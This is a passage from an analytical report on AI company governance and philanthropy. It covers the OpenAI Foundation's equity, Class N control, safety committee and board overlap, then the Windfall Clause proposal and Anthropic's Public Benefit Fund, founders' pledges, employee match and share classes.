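| OpenAI Class N stock | The power to appoint and remove directors, and a veto over some changes | A decision by the Foundation to give it up |

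### The economic stake

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By December 31, its interests in OpenAI Group were worth an estimated $167 billion, according to a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained and Slashdot quotes. The total consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The nonprofit has more assets than any other American charity.

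Both figures are estimates, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. The equity figure implies that the company was worth about $540 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, in a round that brought $122 billion in commitments, and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion by the end of the year. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion.

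The Foundation may own less than 26% by now. If the March investors bought new shares, and the $852 billion included their money, they received about 14% of the company and the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%. That would be worth around $280 billion at the latest valuation. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) still put the stake at 26% in July, so either the Foundation had some protection against dilution or the figure was out of date. OpenAI's agreement with California does not guarantee the Foundation a minimum percentage.

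The right to further shares is harder to value. Whether the Foundation receives them depends on the price of each share, so if OpenAI keeps issuing new ones, its total value must rise more than tenfold, from about $500 billion to well over $5 trillion. The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is an estimate of what the right was worth at the time. If the valuers thought the Foundation had a 10% chance of receiving the extra shares, they must have expected those shares to be worth roughly $268 billion in today's money if the Foundation receives them. At a 25% chance, the figure would be about $107 billion.

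### Control through Class N stock

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms of the Foundation's control. It is one of the two restructuring agreements that OpenAI accepted so that California and Delaware would not object to the exchange. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or create new shares that vote on directors. It can issue Class B stock, another class of shares, in an acquisition without this approval.

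Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's charter lets other shareholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. A two-thirds vote of the shares can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director they thought too cautious but could not install someone they preferred.

The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote hard to win. While it owns 26%, its opponents need about 90% of the other shares to reach two-thirds. If it owned 10%, they would need 74%, and if it owned none, 67%. So although the Foundation would keep its Class N stock if it sold its ordinary shares, the sale would make its chosen directors easier to remove.

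The Foundation's board may give up its Class N stock, whereas the members of a British community interest company can't vote to remove the asset lock. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group or a material weakening of the Class N rights. It must supply all the material facts and pay the reasonable cost of any experts the attorney general hires. The notice gives the attorney general time to negotiate or go to court, but no power to veto the decision.

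### What the Foundation has spent

In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. That is around 0.02% of its year-end assets, but the comparison is unfair because the Foundation had received its shares only two months before the end of the year and could not easily sell them.

On the day of the exchange, the Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health and curing diseases, and to what Taylor called "technical solutions to AI resilience", meaning practical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. It gave no deadline for spending the money.

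The Foundation gave its first timetable in March 2026, when it promised at least $1 billion over the following year. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes this as an early part of the $25 billion. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 杨. It had therefore reached its target several months early in approvals, though not in payments.

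At $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years. Some delay is reasonable, since a charity that rushed to give away billions would probably waste much of the money. In an August job notice, the OpenAI Foundation said there was "much of the organization still left to build". But Taylor had defended the exchange by saying it would give the nonprofit major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. If OpenAI's leaders expect that to happen soon, money the Foundation spends in the 2040s will come too late for the purpose Taylor described.

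The OpenAI Foundation now lists three priority programs, in life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. In September 2026 it announced projects on public health data, forecasting for smallholder farmers, and using AI by voice. It also ran a second round of the People-First AI Fund, which started in 2025 with $50 million for nonprofits and other mission-focused groups.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI's interests could influence which grants the Foundation makes. A safety researcher who finds a serious fault in an OpenAI model costs the company money, while a program that trains unemployed people to use ChatGPT brings it customers. The Foundation could fund the training and neglect the safety research without making any grant that looked improper. Outsiders would have to examine the whole list of grants, and ideally the applications the Foundation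 rejected, to detect such a bias.

### No minimum payout

American tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation appears to be a public charity. The *New York Times* report states that it "is not private", unlike the Gates Foundation and the Lilly Endowment, the country's largest private foundations.

A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. Five percent of $167 billion would be $8.35 billion, more than eight times the Foundation's pledge for its first year of large-scale giving and about 200 times its grants in 2025. A public charity has no such minimum and is exempt from the 20% tax rule that prevents most American private foundations from controlling companies.

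The agreement with California does not set a minimum either. It requires the Foundation's board to carry out the charitable purpose but lets it decide how much to spend and when. A charity that owns shares can keep delaying its spending on the grounds that the shares will be worth more next year, much as managers can avoid ever declaring an excess.

A 5% rule would be difficult to meet for now. OpenAI Group cannot currently pay dividends, so the Foundation would have to borrow money or, at the 2025 valuation, sell about 6% of its equity each year. The buyers would mostly be investors OpenAI Group also wants to attract. The company had trouble raising $20 billion in the autumn of 2026, and a large sale by its main charitable shareholder would have made that harder.

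### Decisions about safety

OpenAI Group's directors usually have a duty to balance different interests, but the restructuring agreements require them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On those issues, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready, and a three-month delay for further testing would cost $3 billion in sales. Directors could weigh the $3 billion against the risk under the ordinary duty, but the mission-only rule bars them from counting it as a loss to stockholders. They could still consider the lost sales if they sincerely believed that the money would pay for safety research, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. The rule doesn't exclude these arguments, because they are about the mission.

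The rule's reach also depends on which decisions concern safety and security. It covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does, but Bracy points out that OpenAI Group's articles of incorporation do not define safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other areas where commerce and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Prices, advertising and most acquisitions presumably remain subject to the ordinary balance.

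The committee belongs to the Foundation, and OpenAI Group must give it a contractual right to approve actions related to safety and security. The committee can order precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. The chair may still attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was chair at the time of the exchange.

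This is the strongest power the Foundation has over the company's conduct. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called it the most important improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. The group mainly doubts that the committee's members, who are part-time directors, can properly oversee thousands of employees in a fast-changing field without full-time staff and outside experts. OpenAI also had not published the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's full authority.

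The nonprofit gave up a broader power in the exchange. Under the old structure, it alone was to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) once OpenAI had built it, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach AGI, Fortune reported. The Foundation can still stop a release on safety grounds, but it no longer has the right to keep AGI out of commercial use for other reasons.

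### Access, independence and reports

The agreements also require OpenAI Group to provide, without charge, the staff, research and AI models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. A charity that funds work on AI risks could gain a lot from early access to the most capable models. The Foundation must use that access in a way that preserves the value of the company's intellectual property, which probably limits what it can share with outside researchers.

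A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, so Sam Altman cannot sit on the committee that sets his salary. But OpenAI Group's board decides who counts as independent, and Not For Private Gain objects that some of the directors OpenAI calls independent have ties to it through other businesses.

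OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In it, the company promises to stop competing with another developer and start helping it if that developer shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and is close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed promise but noted that it does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

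### Two boards with mostly the same members

Most of these protections depend on the Foundation's directors being willing to overrule OpenAI Group's directors. When the exchange took effect, the two boards had the same members, with one exception.

The jobs carry different duties. A Foundation director must serve the mission and the public. As a director of OpenAI Group, the same person must also weigh the interests of Microsoft, employees and other stockholders, except on safety and security. Suppose the Foundation wants to sell $8 billion of shares to pay for medical research while OpenAI Group is trying to raise $20 billion. The directors might want to sell immediately in their Foundation role, but as company directors they would want the Foundation to wait. If it waits, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Foundation's directors judged the delay best for the charity or did what suited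 the company.

Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless" if those directors were loyal mainly to the company. The group suggests that the Class N stock would then mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers to defend against a takeover bid from Elon Musk.

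The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties from OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This means the company helps train the people who supervise it. More importantly, training can't remove a real conflict between the two duties, though it can help directors who confuse them.

The other response was to require that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. California requires this to be a "current" Foundation director, in addition to the safety committee's chair. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, who are not on OpenAI Group's board, but does not specify that they must be existing members.

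In July 2026, David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards, according to *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026). In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, had joined its board. He seems to have joined only that board, since the announcement's title mentions no other. Two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can ask awkward questions and put objections on the record, but the shared directors can still outvote them.

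Some overlap between the boards could help the Foundation catch problems early, because directors who know the business in detail can spot them sooner. A wholly separate board might hear about a dangerous model only after the company had decided to release it. But the chair of the safety committee already gets the company's information and attends its meetings without a seat on its board, and other Foundation directors could do the same. The Danish evidence on foundation-owned companies also suggests that separating the boards need not hurt the business.

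### Whether growth serves the charity

OpenAI's argument for the arrangement, as Taylor put it on the day of the exchange, is that the Foundation's shares will be worth more if the company succeeds, and the Foundation will use them to pay for its philanthropy. At 26%, every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value adds $26 billion to the Foundation's stake, more than its whole spending commitment. The Foundation could never have expected donations on that scale. OpenAI also believes that the business serves the mission directly by making useful AI widely available.

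Because the Foundation owns part of OpenAI, caution can also reduce its wealth. If the safety committee, which is part of the Foundation, delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by $50 billion as a result, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper, 13 times the amount it promised to spend in its first year of large grants.

Not For Private Gain is especially concerned about the right to further shares because it has a deadline. A share price has to grow by about 16.6% a year to rise tenfold in 15 years. At 16% a year it would reach only 9.3 times its starting level, and the Foundation would receive no extra shares. A fairly small slowdown could therefore make a large difference. The strength of the temptation depends on whether the Foundation receives a large block of shares as soon as the price passes the tenfold mark or a number that grows gradually from zero. OpenAI had not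 disclosed those terms when the group wrote its assessment.

OpenAI can answer that the mission-only rule already covers this problem. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule, read literally, forbids directors to consider the value of the Foundation's shares when they make safety decisions. That is a good legal answer, but in practice directors who know exactly what a delay would cost their charity would have to ignore that figure.

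A large long-term owner also has some financial reason to be careful, since a disaster that OpenAI caused could destroy most of the company's value. But this only discourages harms that would lower the share price. If a model made it somewhat easier for criminals to attack hospitals, and nobody could trace the attacks to OpenAI, the victims would be harmed but the share price might not fall.

The Foundation could weaken the incentive by gradually selling ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep control through its Class N stock and have less to lose from each cautious decision. But it would miss some of the gains if OpenAI kept growing, and its directors would be easier to remove. It would still hold the right to further shares, unless it could sell or surrender that right too.

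Bracy, who belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, warns investors about this possibility. She points out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board, while legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price. That is a risk for anyone buying OpenAI shares, but a controlling charity with little financial stake in the next release is probably an improvement for the public.

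### The planned share offering

OpenAI intends to sell shares to the public but has not set a date. On June 8, 2026, it confirmed that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

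By December OpenAI planned to go public in the first half of 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report that Radar Digital summarizes. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it expected. Safety concerns and weak demand may both have contributed to the IPO delay. The company still needs money, since *The Information* reported that it could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

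A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the stock. Public investors would buy shares that cannot elect directors, though they could join a two-thirds vote to remove some. The California agreement requires advance notice of a share offering only if the offering involves one of the changes specified in the agreement, such as a change of control or weaker Class N rights.

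The effect on the Foundation's money would be larger. The Foundation could sell shares in small amounts at a public price, probably after an initial period in which existing shareholders agree not to sell. It would then have much less excuse for spending slowly. Its percentage stake would fall again if OpenAI sold new shares. If the company were worth $1.25 trillion and raised $75 billion, a 26% stake would shrink to about 24.5%.

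A public share price would also let the Foundation's directors and every other shareholder see the financial cost of each safety decision within minutes. If the committee halted a release and the shares fell by 8%, they would know how many billions the charity had lost. Altman's remark about timing suggests that he also sees some tension between a stock-market listing and the work OpenAI says it must do on safety.

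A prospectus would normally explain who controls OpenAI and which rights could give someone more of its shares, so going public might finally reveal how the Foundation's extra shares work. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full, and Bracy wants the regulator to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI does so. She also reports that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations, so investors and the public could learn less about OpenAI than about a much smaller company.

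## Promises to give money or shares

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares in OpenAI Group, so the company cannot take them back. Most other financial commitments by AI companies and their founders are promises of money or stock they have not yet handed over. The table lists the forms such a promise can take, from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

| Form of promise | What it takes to withdraw it | Example |
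|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A change of mind, at some cost in reputation | The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares |
| Board policy | A new decision by the board | An ordinary company's yearly donations |
| Contract | The other party's consent, or payment of damages | The proposed Windfall Clause |
| Charter term | Votes of the board and stockholders, sometimes with an outsider's approval | Patagonia's gift of 1% of its sales |
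| Completed transfer to an independent body | The recipient's agreement | A cash gift to a food bank |

The order is only a rough guide. A group that holds most of the votes may find it easier to get out of a charter term than a contract with a determined counterparty. A firm promise can also be small. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 of Anthropic's new giving in the San Francisco area went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. Anthropic can't get that money back. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's share offering, but each founder can cancel it.

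### When a court will enforce a pledge

American courts generally do not treat a promise to make a gift as a contract, because the donor gets nothing in return. But they have found several ways to enforce such promises to charities. In 1927 New York's highest court enforced a woman's pledge to Allegheny College, which she had partly paid and then withdrawn. The court reasoned that the college, by accepting the first payment, had taken on a duty to set up a memorial fund in her name, so the two sides had made an exchange.

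A charity can also enforce a pledge if it relied on it, for example by hiring a builder. Planning to spend the money may not be enough. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had done little more than put the sum in its budget. Iowa's supreme court, by contrast, enforced a telephone company's written pledge to a college in 1974 without requiring an exchange or proof of reliance, but few other states have done the same.

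In all these cases, a particular charity could show that someone had promised it a particular sum. Anthropic has made at least one such pledge, of $50 million through 2027, to a fund for local nonprofits at the San Francisco Foundation. If the foundation committed grants because of that pledge and Anthropic then withdrew it, the foundation would have a reasonable claim. No charity could say the same of a promise to give a fortune to "philanthropic causes", because the promise isn't made to any particular charity.

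### The Windfall Clause

A company could fix this by signing a contract with someone who can enforce it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI developers commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, and make that commitment before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. They define a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm caused by AI, and could, for instance, pay to retrain people who lose their jobs to it.

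What a company owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like those of an income tax, with each slice of profit bearing its own rate. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these as a preliminary proposal:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Portion of that slice owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
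| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, up to a threshold of $2.68 trillion, which comes to $24.12 billion. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which comes to $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profit.

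World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the obligation would begin at about $120 billion of annual profit, which few companies have ever earned. Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its current revenue were profit. A signatory's board could not change the threshold. Because the threshold rises with the world economy, inflation and ordinary growth would not gradually extend the obligation to large companies without windfall profits.

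The clause has a low expected cost for a company that signs early, and the legal case for it depends on that. Directors must be able to defend a donation as reasonable for the company. Half a trillion dollars a year would be hard to defend, but courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a small startup, but in 2005 nobody could count on the options becoming so valuable.

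"The Windfall Clause" puts the expected cost of signing its proposed pledge in 2019 at about $650 million. This assumes a 1% chance that the company will owe $488 billion every year from 2060, and it discounts future payments by 10% a year. Discounting directly on those assumptions gives closer to $1 billion. Either figure is what a very generous company would give in one or two years. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of cash in 2015, gave $447 million that year.

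The argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. Investors who value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion are probably counting on some chance of profits above the threshold, so its directors would be giving away something already worth a lot of money. But Anthropic needs the argument less because it is a public benefit corporation.

### Taxes, loopholes and incentives

One objection is that governments should instead tax windfall profits and let elected representatives spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but reply that a clause needs only the consent of individual companies, while tax reform needs a political majority, and that a clause could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. The contract could also excuse a company from paying if its combined taxes and donations became too heavy. *Democratising AI* (2023), a survey of ways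 to share control of AI and its profits, also treats the clause as a middle course in case taxes prove insufficient for the windfalls of a near-monopoly.

Avoidance is a more serious worry. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that companies might use contractual loopholes or strategic accounting, but hope that careful drafting and monitoring would prevent much of it. Heavy reinvestment or inflated supplier prices would reduce measured profit and so weaken the clause, as they would any promise based on profit. A company could also owe less by splitting up. At today's world output, a company with $1.2 trillion of profit would owe $10.8 billion, but ten companies with $120 billion each would owe nothing. To prevent this, a contract would have to count related companies together, as tax laws often do.

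Enforcement is harder still if a company refuses to pay. According to the paper, the clause "probably cannot solve" deliberate defiance on its own. The paper also leaves open who would receive and distribute the money, though it calls for a distributor that is effective, accountable and legitimate in the public's eyes. A company could easily ignore a contract with a charity that is weak or under the company's control. By the time the largest payments were due, the company might be earning more than most governments collect in taxes.

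Critics might also expect the clause to weaken a company's incentive to succeed, or to help rivals who refuse to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the formula to avoid both problems. No rate exceeds 50%, so another dollar of profit always leaves the company better off, and a company pays nothing while it is still competing for investors and customers. The paper offers no evidence that a real company would behave as intended, but investors should find the clause much easier to accept than OpenAI's original return cap. The cap took everything above the limit from investors, whereas the clause takes less than a tenth of the enormous profit in the paper's example.

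### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has promised shares instead of profit, without waiting for a windfall. On October 18, 2026, about a month before its stock-market listing, it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It said 5% of its shares would be committed that day, subject to stockholder approval. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic's main example was workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, but thought "bolder approaches may be needed".

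Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares that document with the prospectus Anthropic filed eight days later, and quotes Anthropic's statement that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of its fully diluted total on June 30. That total includes existing shares and those people could still acquire, for example by using stock options. The fund's shares are non-voting Class N stock and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83.

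The board can also issue the fund new shares, equal to up to 2% of the total, each time the share price reaches 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offer price. The stock must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. Ninety trading days take more than four months, so the fund could not have qualified for more shares before the spring of 2027 even if the price had passed the first milestone on the first day.

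The table shows the fund's stake if the board grants the full 2% every time and Anthropic issues no other shares. The stake grows by slightly less than two percentage points with each grant because the new shares also increase the total number of shares.

| Share price | Rise from the offer price | Fund's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | None | 5.0% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 50% | 6.9% | $148 billion |
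| $186.75 | 125% | 8.7% | $286 billion |
| $280.13 | 238% | 10.5% | $528 billion |

Anthropic's value would rise by about $3.6 trillion between the offer price and the last milestone, and the fund could receive almost 13 cents of each added dollar. So the public's share can grow with the company's success, as it would under a Windfall Clause, but the formula only sets a maximum, and the board can decide to give nothing.

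Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it added roughly 1.4 billion shares at the offer price, which reduced the fund's stake to about 4.6%. Future share awards to staff and sales to investors will reduce the stake further unless the board adds to it. On November 23 the shares closed at $87.64, and they would have to rise another 42% to reach the first milestone of $124.50.

Anthropic contrasts the fund with the growing stock awards that technology companies often promise their executives, writing that it is "directing that equity to the public benefit". The contrast fairly describes who should gain. But the fund has no contractual right to the next 2%, whereas an executive who meets the targets in such an award usually has a contractual right to the shares and can sue for them.

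### Whether the fund has given anything away

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as "a new entity within the company". Anthropic has moved the shares to its own subsidiary, so any dividend paid on them would stay within the company. Anthropic does not count the shares as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. Other stockholders will bear the cost when the shares, or the money from selling them, go to someone outside Anthropic.

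Anthropic's board decides when that happens. According to the prospectus passages that Token Runner quotes, the board will determine the fund's distributions until it adopts a governance structure, and the shares may be donated, transferred "or otherwise sold". A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, which offers some reassurance, but those directors still owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders. Anyone who bought all of Anthropic would also acquire the fund.

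In the announcement, Anthropic made the commitment subject to stockholders' approval. Eight days later it reported that it had contributed the shares, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the prospectus. Anthropic has not made the result easy to check, though stockholders may well have approved the fund, since those of a private Delaware company can usually do so by signing written consents without a public meeting.

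No gift from the fund was publicly known by late November. Canelakes reports that, as of November 23, Anthropic had announced no timetable for distributions and was still promising to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. A company spokesperson had said that the $500,000 for San Francisco charities did not come from the fund. The slow start is not suspicious in itself, since the fund was five weeks old and few organizations could spend $70 billion well at short notice.

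Anthropic chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3), the usual form for an American charity, because an LLC can move more easily between different kinds of giving. A charity has to serve charitable purposes, so it might struggle to justify paying every worker in a declining trade, including those who don't need help. An LLC can make such payments, invest in a business, and donate to an ordinary charity.

The same flexibility removes protections for the public. A charity's assets must stay in charitable use, and a private foundation funded by a single company with $70 billion of stock would generally have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year. Anthropic's LLC has no minimum payout. An LLC can also fund lobbying and political giving, but Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's equity for either. Anthropic made this promise in the announcement but did not repeat it in the prospectus, according to Token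 Runner. The promise does not cover the company's other money, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards.

For now the fund works much like a board policy, even though it is backed by real shares. Anthropic could change that without losing the flexibility it wants by giving the shares to a separate body with its own trustees, or by requiring in its charter that the fund distribute some percentage each year. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, compares the fund with the OpenAI Foundation. Although the Foundation's board overlaps with OpenAI Group's, the Foundation is a legally separate charity, so the company can't use the Foundation's shares to pay its own bills.

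### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity in the company. The prospectus wording covers only their Anthropic shares, though news reports sometimes describe the pledge as 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. Eighty percent of that is about 1.35 billion shares, worth $79 billion at the last private price before the listing and $112 billion at the offer price.

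Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the reasoning in a January 2026 essay. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and tells investors that they have no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. A charity could not use the Allegheny College case to enforce the pledges, because the founders have accepted nothing in exchange and named no one who could rely on the money. The word "revocable" would probably defeat a claim even in Iowa.

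The founders could not yet have handed over most of their shares in any case. They agreed not to sell for up to a year after the prospectus of November 18, although they may be able to sell some of the stock after about 180 days. When they do give, they can use charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity whose donor can't take the money back but can recommend how the charity spends it. The gift is legally complete once it is made, but the law sets no deadline for passing the money on, so a founder could fulfill the whole pledge years before any of the money reached a hospital or a laboratory.

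The founders would lose little of their influence over Anthropic by giving the shares away, which makes the pledge easier to keep. Together they control just over half of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and Sataua notes that each founder keeps a say in how to use it even while holding only 2% of the Class A shares they owned at the listing.

### The employee match

Anthropic's employees can also pledge stock to charity, and about half of them do. The company contributes three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer staff. If an early employee pledges $10 million of stock, Anthropic adds $30 million and the charity eventually receives $40 million.

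These terms appear in plan documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, so the match is closer to a contract than the company's other promises. Anthropic already recorded $541 million of expense for the program in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, and almost four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It has recorded no comparable expense for giving the fund its 5%, as expected for shares that have not left the company.

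According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated in November that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion. The match would average $2.30 for each dollar pledged, which suggests that nearly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. Early employees received their shares when the company was worth far less, so a fairly small number of people probably account for most of the money.

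Charities will have to wait for this money because most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, as Pollard (2026) explains in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Groups working on causes from global health to animal welfare are already trying to attract the new donors. Pollard cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That would be an increase of about 6% over the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025.

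The donors will choose the causes, and some people will dislike their choices. Olson points out that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good, and that the Trump White House has sharply criticized it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted windfall money to go through a distributor that the public would regard as fair. That standard is reasonable for a fund that a company creates in the public's name, but personal gifts do not have to meet it.

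### How Anthropic reaches 20%

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That total combines the new fund, the founders' pledges and the employee program. The company has not published the split, but the share counts and TechCrunch's estimates, which assumed $95 a share, give an approximate one. The percentages are based on the fully diluted share count on June 30.

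| Part | Shares | Percentage of the company | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | In a subsidiary that Anthropic owns |
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | Revocable |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | 1.4% | Mostly still subject to limits on sales and gifts |
| Company match | 560 million | 3.3% | Due under a written plan |
| Total | 3.0 billion | 17.7% | |

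The missing two percentage points (approximately) may be due to rounding, or to matches Anthropic expects to make on later pledges. The founders account for the largest part of the total, and any of them can withdraw. If all seven did, the total would fall to just under 10% of the company, and about half of that would be shares Anthropic still holds through its subsidiary.

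## Who chooses the directors

Anthropic's directors will decide when its Public Benefit Fund gives money away and who receives it. They also decide what the company's mission requires, because its wording settles very little. The people who choose the directors therefore have more influence over the mission than the people who wrote it. For example, a director can cite "responsible development" to support releasing a powerful model early, on the grounds that this keeps careful developers ahead of careless ones, or to support waiting six months. Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations would probably protect either decision.

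### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates economic rights from voting rights more thoroughly than most listed companies do. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which Anthropic offered to the public. The table follows the description on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement.

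| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| Anthropic Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, or LTBT | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
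| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders' single Class F share carries enough votes to decide it, so people who bought shares in the November listing can't elect a director without the founders' support. Anthropic sold them 1.127 billion shares, including the underwriters' extra allotment. Those shares made up about 7% of the company and carried roughly 5% of the general vote.

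Amazon and Google have even less say. Zinner puts their holdings at 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, or slightly less once the underwriters' extra shares are counted. All of these holdings are Anthropic Class N shares. If either company sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and the buyer gets votes. This would not weaken the founders, because their 50.1% stays fixed no matter how many Class A shares exist.

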